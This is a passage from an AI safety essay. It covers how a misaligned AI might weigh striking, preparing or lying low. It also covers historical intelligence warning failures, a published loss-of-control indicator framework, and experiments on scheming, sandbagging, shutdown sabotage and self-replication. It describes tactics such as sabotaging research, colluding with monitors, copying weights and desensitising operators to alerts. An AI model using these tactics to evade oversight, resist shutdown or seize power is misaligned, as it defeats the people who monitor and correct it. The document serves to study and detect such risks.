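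Multiplying a successor's chance of taking over by its chance of sharing the earlier model's goals gives a rough value for w. If those chances are 40% and 75%, w is 0.3. If the chance of shared goals is only 5%, w is 0.02. The two agents in the table could therefore be the same model with different beliefs about its successors. Hubinger's view that similar training produces similar goals implies a high w. Redwood Research is more doubtful, because a model might care specifically about itself, and because two misaligned models might have picked up their goals more or less at random. It adds that a developer could vary the training data between generations to make shared goals less likely. The table implies that this would also make each generation more impatient.

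The post illustrates the problem with a fictional model called CoCo-Q, which has fully automated software engineering at an AI company by March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but knows it is too weak. It finds several security holes in its data centre but doesn't exploit them, because none is likely enough to lead to power to justify the risk. It occasionally and quietly sabotages research that might expose it. CoCo-Q never attempts a takeover, and the company never learns that it was misaligned. Its successor, CoCo-R, later causes a takeover.

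CoCo-Q's restraint makes sense even though an all-or-nothing agent in its last months may seem to have nothing to lose. The agent picks the best of its options, even if all of them are poor. If striking would succeed 0.5% of the time and a friendly successor has a 1% chance of winning, the agent should lie low. Its sabotage then counts as preparation for the successor's takeover. Redwood Research lists other things a model in this position could do for a successor, such as writing insecure software or colluding with it when one is supposed to monitor the other.

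*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI whose goal may not survive further training. For such an AI, being retrained to pursue a different goal is no better than being deleted. The post suggests that the AI would weigh how quickly its goal is eroding against how quickly its chances of a successful takeover are improving.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI's takeover attempt would have a 5% chance of success today, and that this chance rises by five percentage points with each month it waits. Each month there is also a 10% chance that retraining changes the AI's goal or that its developer retires it. Its best plan is then to wait eight or nine months, when an attempt would have a 45% or 50% chance of success. If the monthly risk is 30%, its best plan is to act after two months, with a 15% chance of success, and if the risk is 40%,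 after one month, with a 10% chance.

An AI might escape this pressure by learning to steer its own training so that its goal survives, which researchers call gradient hacking. *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that this helps only if the AI learns to do it before it becomes capable of attempting a takeover. Otherwise, the first attempt will still be hurried and badly prepared. The post concludes that the first AI able to make a serious attempt might be weaker than people usually imagine, perhaps still below human level at many tasks.

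One reader of the post thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would already think quite rationally, so reckless AIs would be too weak to matter. Another replied that an AI could reason very well about the world but poorly about its own values and future versions, since training may never have selected for reasoning well about those.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, expects AI failures to grow gradually in size, so that people see many of them before any could be fatal. In the discussion under his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter allowed that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, for fear of stronger rivals later, and agreed that the attempt would be a warning. But the commenter argued that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation,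 and that people could not be sure that what they had learned from the weaker AI would still apply.

Another participant described an AI that will strike when it estimates its chances of success at 23%. Its estimate rises by one percentage point a day, and everything looks fine until day 23. A very cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it strikes on day 18. If the attempt failed, the company would have its evidence, but there would be an 18% chance of losing everything.

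Barak objected that this story involves a single AI that cares only about takeover. If many copies from several companies all had such plans, people would probably catch some of them, even if each had calculated its chances correctly. Barak also doubted that a model would identify with later models closely enough to hide its goals for their sake. Another commenter asked whether that would change if all the scheming AIs were perfect allies, each indifferent to which of them won. This is again the disagreement over w, because perfect allies could wait, while the AIs Barak describes gain little by waiting and so reveal themselves.

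### Systems that misjudge their chances

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its odds of success. titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that some AIs will badly misjudge their odds, and that these will be the first to attack. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his teammates are still planning, and gets the whole team killed.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, supports the argument with simulations that serve only as illustrations. In the simplest, a thousand AIs are secretly planning to take over, and each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years. The estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Most of these AIs would win if they got the chance, but the most overconfident one usually attacks after about four years and spoils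 it for the rest.

The timing of the first attack depends heavily on the number of AIs. With ten plotters, the first attack usually comes after about seven and a half years, which is still too early. With three, it has a reasonable chance of coming on time. Each AI's estimate has an even chance of being too low, so the probability that nobody attacks early halves with each additional AI. It is one in eight for three AIs and about one in a thousand for ten. These figures hold only if the estimates are independent, which they would not be for near-identical copies of one model.

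In a second simulation, developers release better AIs over five years. The preparation time the AIs need falls from ten years to one, and their estimates of it become more accurate. The early models are so optimistic that the first attack typically comes after 1.7 years, more than seven years too soon. titotal also found that the AIs win if releases are spread over fifty years and the earliest models need a century to prepare. Even the most overoptimistic estimates are then long enough for a competent successor to finish preparing before the earlier models attack. Cutting the century to seventy years made the first attack premature again.

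None of these simulations includes monitors that might catch an AI while it is preparing, but overconfidence also affects whether it prepares at all. In the five-step example, suppose the agent believes an unprepared strike has a 50% chance of success, when the true chance is 5%. If the detection risk is 0.15 per step, preparing is worth about 0.40, less than the 0.5 the agent expects from striking unprepared, so it strikes at once. An agent with w = 0.3 and an accurate view of its odds would prepare. The systems most likely to attempt a takeover and fail, which would itself be a warning, may therefore be the least likely to give any sign beforehand.

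One failed attack could set off others. titotal suggests that the remaining AIs would expect a security crackdown and become desperate. In the example, w would fall for all of them at once. If it drops from 0.3 to 0.02 while the detection risk is 0.3, agents that were lying low start to prepare, and monitors catch about five in six of them. A scare might therefore expose AIs that had been silent for years, but it would also give any AI that could win without preparation a reason to hurry.

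The AI with the worst judgement may also be bad at fighting, and people could take its weak attack as proof that there is nothing to fear. titotal thinks this would be a problem only if such attacks were rare, since a series of ever stronger ones would be hard to ignore. The argument as a whole also depends on there being many misaligned AIs. If there are only one or two, and they judge their chances well, none will attack too early and alert people to the danger.

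### Paying an AI to behave

The remaining assumption is the all-or-nothing payoff itself. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, who wrote the proposal on risk-averse AIs for Forethought, want developers to train AIs for which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If such an AI turned out to be misaligned, people could pay it to cooperate. They suggest aiming for a utility function of the form

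u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where x is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. However large x becomes, utility never exceeds 1. With α at 0.01, a few hundred dollars already brings the AI most of the way there, and the rest of the universe adds very little.

Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, and that success would bring it vast wealth while failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 would be enough to make it cooperate. Paid as a wage, that is roughly ten cents a day. An AI with a much smaller α of one millionth would need about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for the work of a very capable system.

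Payment deters preparation by raising w, the value of lying low. In the five-step example, a 51% chance of $394 makes lying low worth about 0.5 to the first of these AIs, so it stops preparing once the detection risk exceeds 0.11 per step. If it were at least 90% sure of generous pay, it would not prepare even if nobody were watching. An AI with an all-or-nothing payoff would have no use for a comfortable income except to fund a takeover, so paying it might help it prepare.

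The scheme may fail with very capable AIs, because no sum will keep an AI loyal if it is more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid. In a LessWrong discussion of the Forethought proposal, Thornley calculated that an AI with α at 0.01 and a salary worth $800, if it trusted its employer completely, would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. An AI can also be too risk-averse. Forethought gives the example of an AI that steals $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, rather than taking a 51% chance of $394 for honest work. Such an AI would commit petty thefts that an all-or-nothing agent would avoid, and these would be an early sign of disloyalty.

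Nobody yet knows whether such training would work. An AI might pretend to be risk-averse, or might learn to be cautious with small sums but abandon that caution when it could gain control of the world. Thornley reported that in small experiments, on models with about 8 billion parameters, the effects of training on low stakes carried over to high stakes well but far from perfectly.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a different objection, that risk-averse AIs would give no warning shots and would rebel only when it was too late to stop them. The reply was that people could pay an AI to show evidence of its own misalignment, which would warn them much as a warning shot would, but without the damage. For instance, they could give it $1,000 to spend as it liked and see what it bought. This test would probably work on an AI with modest wants, but an all-or-nothing agent would do better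 to hide its misalignment by giving the money to charity.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion went further and suggested that AIs that take risks might be better. If an AI attempts a takeover that it is very unlikely to win, people catch it and learn a great deal, whereas risk-averse AIs might do nothing, or accept payments, until a later AI could win. Thornley replied, in an answer that also appears in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the proposal, that an AI would not try unless it had some real chance of winning, perhaps more than 1%, and that this is a large risk to run on purpose. An attempt would also have to get quite far before it convinced anyone that it was a takeover attempt, and by then its chances of success would be even higher. The AI might even have arranged for a failed attempt to look like a well-meant mistake.

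The critic agreed that people might explain away a failed takeover, but still thought one would persuade far more people than complicated laboratory evidence from an AI that had taken a deal. The critic leaned towards risk-averse AIs, perhaps with some less cautious ones kept for experiments, but still worried that training for caution could produce a schemer too cautious to do anything that might expose it, including accepting the money.

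## Warning before surprise attacks and coups

Generals planning surprise attacks and coup plotters also have good reason to look harmless until they strike, and intelligence services have spent decades trying to detect their preparations. The services' standard method, called indications and warning, is to work out in advance what an opponent would have to do before an attack and then watch for those steps. The history of this method includes real plots that can be compared with the invented ones discussed so far.

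### Listing what an attacker must do first

Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) describes the method. Grabo worked for US intelligence from 1942 to 1980, mostly on warning, and wrote the original text as a classified textbook in the early 1970s.

Around 1948, American agencies began listing the steps that the Soviet Union might take before going to war. Grabo names three sources for such a list. The first is logic and long precedent, which show that any attacker must at least get supplies to its forces, move them or put them on alert, and give the order. The second is the opponent's military doctrine, which supplies more specific items, so that a single entry for mobilisation might become a dozen. The third is the opponent's behaviour in a recent war or crisis, which Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace. Analysts revised their Soviet lists after watching the preparations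 for the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

Grabo did not expect too much of the lists, because even a major mobilisation involves only a small part of the items on a long list, and the best collection system will observe only a fraction of those. The last steps before an attack are among the hardest to detect in time. Signs may become rarer as the attack approaches, perhaps because the attacker has finished preparing. Analysts sometimes said that warning "ran out" ten days or two weeks before an attack, and anyone who read only the latest reports could easily conclude that the danger had passed.

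The interval between preparation and attack also varies widely. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months. In 1956, the Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare to suppress the Hungarian revolt.

Grabo judges the purpose of a military build-up largely by its cost. States rarely pay for a large concentration of force unless they expect to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best single sign of intent.

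A correct warning does not help if nobody acts on it. On 3 October 1950, China told the Indian ambassador that it would enter the Korean War if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. American forces detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October, and on 15 November an intelligence committee in Washington issued a warning that Grabo considers substantial, though not forceful. Nobody ordered a halt to the Allied advance, and China began its massive offensive on 26 November.

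### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Japan's navy spent most of a year preparing to attack Pearl Harbor. Pilots practised dropping torpedoes in shallow water, and the Japanese consulate in Honolulu reported on the ships in the harbour. Six aircraft carriers gathered in the remote Kuril Islands and sailed on 26 November 1941 under radio silence.

American officials saw several signs of this. Codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including a September request for the Honolulu consulate to divide the harbour into zones and report which ships lay in each. Naval intelligence lost track of the carriers. On 27 November, Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning, but the likely targets listed were in South-East Asia, where Japanese forces were visibly heading. On the morning of 7 December, an American destroyer sank a midget submarine outside the harbour. A radar crew then picked up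 the approaching aircraft, which an officer took for American bombers due from California.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains the failure by distinguishing signals, which are pieces of evidence that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so the message about harbour zones was less clear at the time than it looks today. The carriers had dropped out of radio contact before while in home waters, so losing contact with them again did not necessarily mean an attack was coming. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant evidence but could not pick it out from the evidence that supported other expectations, such as an attack further west or sabotage in Hawaii.

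A developer that records more of what its AI agents do will collect more noise along with any additional signals. The records will help only if someone has a good idea of what to look for.

### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Noise does less to explain why Israel was surprised on 6 October 1973, because Israeli observers saw and reported most of the build-up. Egypt massed troops, artillery and bridging equipment along the Suez Canal, while Syria reinforced its positions facing the Golan Heights.

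Egypt described its movements as an annual exercise. The Soviet Union had used similar cover in June 1968, when it moved troops into Czechoslovakia, ostensibly for a Warsaw Pact exercise, as Grabo mentions. An exercise is good cover because it requires many of the same steps as an attack, so seeing those steps more clearly does not help an analyst tell the two apart.

Israeli military intelligence also assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. As long as analysts trusted these assumptions, they could explain each new sign as part of the exercise or as Syrian nervousness.

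An earlier alarm made matters worse. In the spring of 1973, a similar build-up had led Israel to raise its readiness and call up some reservists, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, but no attack came. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and he seemed to have been right. In the autumn he again thought it unlikely, even after the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. The night before the attack, a well-placed Egyptian source told Israel that war would begin the next day. Israel ordered full mobilisation the next morning, and the attack started early that afternoon.

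An opponent could produce this effect on purpose by repeating a harmless build-up until the other side stops responding. An AI agent could repeatedly make large, harmless file transfers so that its operators learn to dismiss the alert that stealing its weights would trigger.

### The Moscow coup, 1991

On 19 August 1991, Soviet television announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee was taking power. In fact, the plotters were holding him at his holiday home in Crimea. *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya, 2011) identifies their leaders as Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB security service, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister. They acted the day before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty that would have weakened the central government.

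Several people had foreseen the coup attempt. In June, Moscow's mayor gave the American embassy the names of four conspirators, including Kryuchkov and Yazov. The ambassador, Jack Matlock, recalled in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2011) that Washington told him to warn Gorbachev. He did, but left out the names because he could not confirm them.

President George H. W. Bush also telephoned Gorbachev in June with a warning, and Gorbachev told him not to worry. Gorbachev explained after the coup that he had thought only a madman would attempt one, since any sensible person could see that it would solve nothing, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Bush Warned Him About Coup Plot, Gorbachev Says* (1991). He was right about the outcome, but the plotters did not see it. The White House was unsure whether its information in June had concerned the same plot.

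American analysts had also identified the likely trigger. *The CIA Vindicated*, by Berkowitz and Richelson, describes an April CIA memorandum that listed several signs of danger: hardliners had spoken publicly of using the army to restore order, officers sympathetic to democracy had lost important posts, and the security forces had shown they could quickly move large numbers of troops into Moscow. On 17 August, the president's daily intelligence brief warned of last-minute opposition to the treaty. Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, recalled telling Bush to take this seriously because the hardliners were about to lose their last chance. His superior, Brent Scowcroft, insisted that he had received no warning of an imminent coup. In *U.S. Experts Saw Coup--and Its Failure--Coming* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1991), officials said they had known too little about the plans for Bush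 to act.

The plotters had prepared so badly that there was little for American intelligence to detect. Berkowitz and Richelson contrast the coup with the Soviet crackdown in Vilnius, Lithuania, that January, which American intelligence had predicted partly from troop movements and new communications links. In August, many army and KGB units did not know their mission even as the coup began. The plotters made no effective attempt to seize Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who went on to lead the resistance, and they did little to silence hostile broadcasters. American analysts quickly concluded from these omissions that the coup would probably fail. Key army units disobeyed orders, and the coup collapsed within three days.

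Berkowitz and Richelson set out to defend the CIA, and the officials they interviewed had reputations to protect, so they may overstate how good the warnings were. They attribute the scarcity of signs partly to the plotters skipping necessary steps. This explanation is more persuasive, because the same omissions help to explain why the coup failed.

However, the case gives only limited support to the claim that a takeover requires visible preparation. Kryuchkov and Yazov already commanded the KGB and the army, much as an AI might already have broad permissions over its developer's computers. They also had reason to hurry. Gorbachev suspected that they had bugged a private discussion about personnel changes and had learned from it that they would lose their posts. According to the *Los Angeles Times* (1995), the CIA had predicted in May that delay would weaken any such plot because the security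 services were fragmenting. The plotters resembled an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon and attempts a takeover despite poor odds.

### Whether failures of warning are inevitable

In each of these cases, someone in authority had relevant evidence before the attack. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argues that no reorganisation of intelligence can prevent such failures, because evidence is ambiguous, analysts are ambivalent about it, and the reforms that follow a disaster weaken over time. He attributes major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

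Betts also thinks that the usual remedies are impractical or create new problems. Worst-case analysis would have required Israel to mobilise for every large Egyptian exercise, at great expense each time. An official devil's advocate can challenge a comfortable theory, but colleagues may discount the challenge because making it is that person's job.

Betts's argument implies that some warnings will always fail, but it does not establish how many. We cannot work this out from famous cases either, because historians pay most attention to the surprises. If a warning leads a country to strengthen its defences and the enemy stays at home, there is no attack to write about, and the warning may look like a mistake. When no attack followed Israel's alert in the spring of 1973, nobody could tell from this whether the alarm had been false or the alert had deterred an attack. Grabo makes the related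 point that when a crisis subsides, some doubt always remains about how many of the observed steps were really preparations for war.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a rare well-known exception. Grabo argues that Soviet leaders read the signs correctly, concluded that an American attack was likely, and therefore withdrew their missiles in time.

A simple count of successes would also be misleading. Grabo thinks intelligence services usually judge intentions correctly, but most of those judgements are that nothing new will happen. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes treating warning outcomes as a spectrum from full success to complete failure. The 1991 coup would fall somewhere in the middle, since analysts foresaw its trigger and its weakness but did not know enough to prevent it.

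### Seven indicators and six levels for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted indications and warning to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators, drawn partly from discussions with AI companies and safety researchers:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, or coordinating with other AIs to get around human control.
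- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs, whether by misstatement or by omission.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining tools, permissions or human help beyond what the system is allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is the wrong one in new situations.
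- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less aligned over the course of deployment.

Grabo's lists contain steps towards one act, whereas most of these indicators are kinds of misbehaviour that may not lead to anything further. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralisation with a chatbot that always agrees with its users because agreement earned high ratings in training. That chatbot is a problem, but it isn't preparing for anything. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the indicator closest to a preparatory step, and self-preservation can include one, such as a model copying its weights. An agent that is avoiding attention might show none of the seven indicators.

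The report also sets out warning levels, which depend on where the indications appear, how often, and in what combinations.

| Level | Main criteria |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or deployment |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployment, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several incidents in deployment; two or more indicators in the same system; indications becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
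| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale |

A behaviour seen only in the laboratory moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it appears in a deployed system, and to Level 3 when it recurs across deployments. In an Institute for Security and Technology *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what has happened. People may have little time to respond at that point. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that a system at Level 4 may already be widely used, and that AI systems can act faster than people can react.

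The February report took no position on the current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to a group of recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions against real systems. It did so mainly because the behaviour had reached real systems and the cases converged on unauthorised resource acquisition. The Institute thought the agents were intent on completing their tasks and had no broader goal.

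The same evidence could support a higher level. The Institute found two indicators in one of the cases and three in another, and these combinations appear among the criteria for Levels 3 and 4. The schema links many criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case must meet. Level 2 is reasonable if one combination of indicators isn't enough, since the incidents were not widespread. But policymakers will find it hard to tie a fixed response to each level if two careful readers can rate the same events two levels apart.

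### How far AI resembles an army or a conspiracy

An army has to move many people and a lot of equipment, which takes time and is hard to hide. A model's weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and an agent that works entirely on computers it already controls may not need to move anything. If it wanted to run many copies of itself elsewhere, it would need something more like an army's supply train, because the copies would require many chips and a lot of electricity.

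Coup plotters have to rely on other people, who may leak the plan or disobey orders. Two months before the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, Moscow's mayor passed on the plotters' names, and the coup failed when army units disobeyed. An AI might avoid both problems if it needs help only from copies of itself, as the comparison with mutineers suggested.

Preparatory steps are also weaker evidence of intent in software, because they can take very little effort. A government does not mass tanks on a border by accident, but a harmless AI agent might carelessly save a password it has come across. One stored password should therefore cause much less concern than tanks massed on a border.

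Anyone writing an indicator list for AI also cannot study how the opponent behaved in a real attack, a source Grabo thought theory could never replace. There is no known AI takeover attempt, so the list has to rest on logic and lesser incidents. A model may know what is on the list, since developers train models on public text and the Institute has published its indicators.

AI developers have some advantages that no intelligence service has had. They usually own or rent the computers their agents run on and can record nearly every command an agent issues there, whereas Grabo could hope to see only a fraction of what an enemy army did. They can also put the same model through the same situation hundreds of times.

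A developer loses very little by pausing a single agent for an hour, so it can also tolerate far more false alarms than Israel could in 1973. It would lose much more by withdrawing a model that millions of people use, and when facing that decision it would be under much the same pressure to find an innocent explanation.

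## Controlled tests of preparatory behaviour in AI models

AI researchers can place a model in an artificial situation, leave a password or a copy of its weights within reach, and record what it does. Such experiments might show whether models take preparatory steps when they have the chance, and whether the models that take them go on to do worse things. An intelligence service cannot stage an enemy's preparations for war in this way to learn what they look like.

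The results mean little unless readers distinguish capability, which is whether a model can do something if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries. A researcher who orders a model to copy itself learns about its capability. Success is not evidence of disloyalty, because the model is following instructions. Propensity is harder to measure because the result depends heavily on what the researchers tell the model first.

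### Apollo Research's tests in 2024

The best-known early tests of propensity come from Apollo Research, an organisation that checks AI models for deceptive behaviour. Earlier in 2024, before those tests, it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o on 14 tasks that measured how well the model could reason about itself and about what others believe. GPT-4o answered questions about other people's beliefs well but was much weaker when it had to use such reasoning as an agent. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Apollo therefore thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming.

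In December 2024, Apollo published *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, which covers six models and six scenarios. "In-context" means that the model's goal and its reasons to scheme came mainly from the material it read during the test. In one scenario, the instructions told the model to spread renewable energy as fast as possible over the long term, and to achieve that goal at all costs. While doing an ordinary task, the model found a memo saying that its developers would soon replace it with a model that had a different goal. It could also reach a server holding files that supposedly contained its weights. In another scenario, the model read that a monitoring system would restrict it when it pursued its goal, and it could switch that system off.

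All six models except GPT-4o schemed in at least one scenario. The most serious acts were rare. OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off the monitoring in about 5% of runs and to copy the weights in about 2%. When o1 did scheme, it kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions.

The words "at all costs" matter a great deal. An employee told to protect a forest at all costs, who then learns that her manager plans to sack her and fell the trees, has nearly been ordered to disobey him. Apollo did see rare cases of scheming when the model was given a goal without such urging. In another scenario, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. It did this even when its instructions contained no goal. Apollo attributed this to a goal of staying helpful, which the model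 had learned in training. The result is modest, but it is better evidence about unprompted preparation than the attempted weight theft.

### Copying a model to another machine

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, introduced RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests cover obtaining weights and compute, setting up a copy on that compute, and keeping the copy running. In one task, the model has to buy computing time from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and compute and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

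In these tests, researchers tell the model what to do, and the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. The Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself. RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a high total score does not show that a model could complete the whole sequence.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose weights are public. Air and colleagues excluded refusals from their success rates, but the rates in the last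 column of the table include them.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
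| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

In a separate run, the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights through a chain of three servers in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defenders, so the figures overstate what these models could do against a well-run company. Even so, the later stages, which the models of 2025 failed to complete, are no longer very difficult.

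GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. This is reassuring about misuse but is little evidence about takeover risk, because a model with a hidden goal of escaping would also have good reason to refuse when a stranger asked it to demonstrate how.

Some agents downloaded the public weights from the internet instead of copying them from the machine they were on. A model with public weights can therefore replicate without a large transfer out of its operator's network. A developer that keeps its weights private can still watch for such a transfer.

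### How much the instructions matter

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios, each built around an ordinary task that an agent could complete honestly. They then systematically varied the instructions by adding or removing a long-term goal, a threat, hints and monitoring. In one scenario, the agent audits a bank's computer security. Its instructions say that its contract will end if it finds nothing serious, and that its long-term goal is to establish lasting access and make the bank dependent on it. An agent that secures such access has taken a preparatory step, but it has also followed its instructions.

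o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Qwen3 schemed in 74% to 81% of runs when their instructions included a long-term goal. With no goal, threat or hint, they schemed in 22% to 32% of runs, and adding only a threat raised that rate by 2 to 8.5 percentage points. All four models are now more than a year old.

A 22% rate of unprompted scheming would be alarming if it described ordinary work, but there is reason to think it is too high. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during a trial run that included a goal and a hint, so they had already excluded the scenarios in which every model behaved well.

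The other reason concerns the AI judge that classified runs as scheming. Against human labels, its accuracy was 83%, its precision (the share of flagged runs that really were scheming) was also 83%, and it missed no scheming. These figures are possible only if the judge flagged every run in the sample. The comparison therefore shows that the judge catches scheming, but not that it can recognise a harmless run. If its false alarm rate is high, much of the 22% could be harmless.

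Monitoring did not deter scheming as the decision model would predict. When the instructions said that someone was watching the agent's actions but not its reasoning, scheming rose by about five percentage points in each of three closed models, for example from 71% to 76% in o1. With 400 scenarios, a five-point difference in any one model could easily be chance, though scheming rose in all three. The instructions in these runs also contained a hint about how to pursue the goal, so the models may have interpreted the sentence about monitoring as another hint.

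A threat to the model's existence can also change the result. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes earlier tests by Palisade Research, in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt added that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that an agent with less to gain by waiting should take more risks, but the models may instead have treated the added text as a clue to what the experimenter expected. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, have since included persistent threats of termination in a test of self-replication, which makes its results hard to interpret for the same reason.

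A test that leaves out the threat can still be ambiguous. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models were given access to software that manages large groups of servers, and more than half tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. Engineers use such software to start extra copies of an overloaded service, so some of those models may simply have been doing what a competent engineer would do.

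### Predicting failures from smaller signs

Even if models take preparatory steps mostly when a prompt pushes them to, the steps could be useful warnings if they distinguished dangerous models from safe ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to test this in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They start from a criminological theory that a crime requires a motive, the ability to commit it and weak supervision. They divide the AI equivalents into 13 aspects and measure these with 29 tasks.

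| Factor | Aspects | One of the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy | See whether the model abandons a settled choice once that choice threatens its survival |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, cyber capability, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Repair real faults in software |
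| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Tell whether a monitoring program is present |

Each task gives a score between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, and then multiply:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E.

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score about 0.11. Because the three values are multiplied, a model with no misaligned motive scores zero however capable it is, whereas an average would still give it a middling score. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are useful for ranking models but are not probabilities.

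To test whether the score predicted anything, Huang and colleagues ran the same models through 400 simulated cases, with 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios fall into four groups. In the first, an agent expands its own abilities without permission, for example by preparing to train a copy of itself on harmful data. In the second, it harms a rival program to get more memory. The third involves hidden aims, such as keeping a secret copy of malware it was ordered to destroy. In the fourth, several AIs cooperate, and one may persuade a more privileged agent to hand over its access. Several of these acts would count as preparatory steps if the agent took them to enable a later takeover. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the specified harmful act and the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

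Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the failure rate rose exactly in line with the score, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship. Huang and colleagues also calculated a separate score for each scenario, using only the aspects relevant to it. The correlation was 0.57 across all pairs of model and scenario, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four groups.

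Capability does not explain these differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Most models recognised monitoring well (situational awareness averaged 0.71), but few acted against it (sabotage averaged 0.21 and sandbagging 0.18).

Some evidence also suggests that changing the factors changes the outcome. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to behave better on its three worst motives (self-preservation, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy). Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, about 28 fewer failures in 400 cases. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at, the rate fell to 22%. These results support the framework more strongly than the correlation alone, although they come from a single model.

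### How far to trust the correlation

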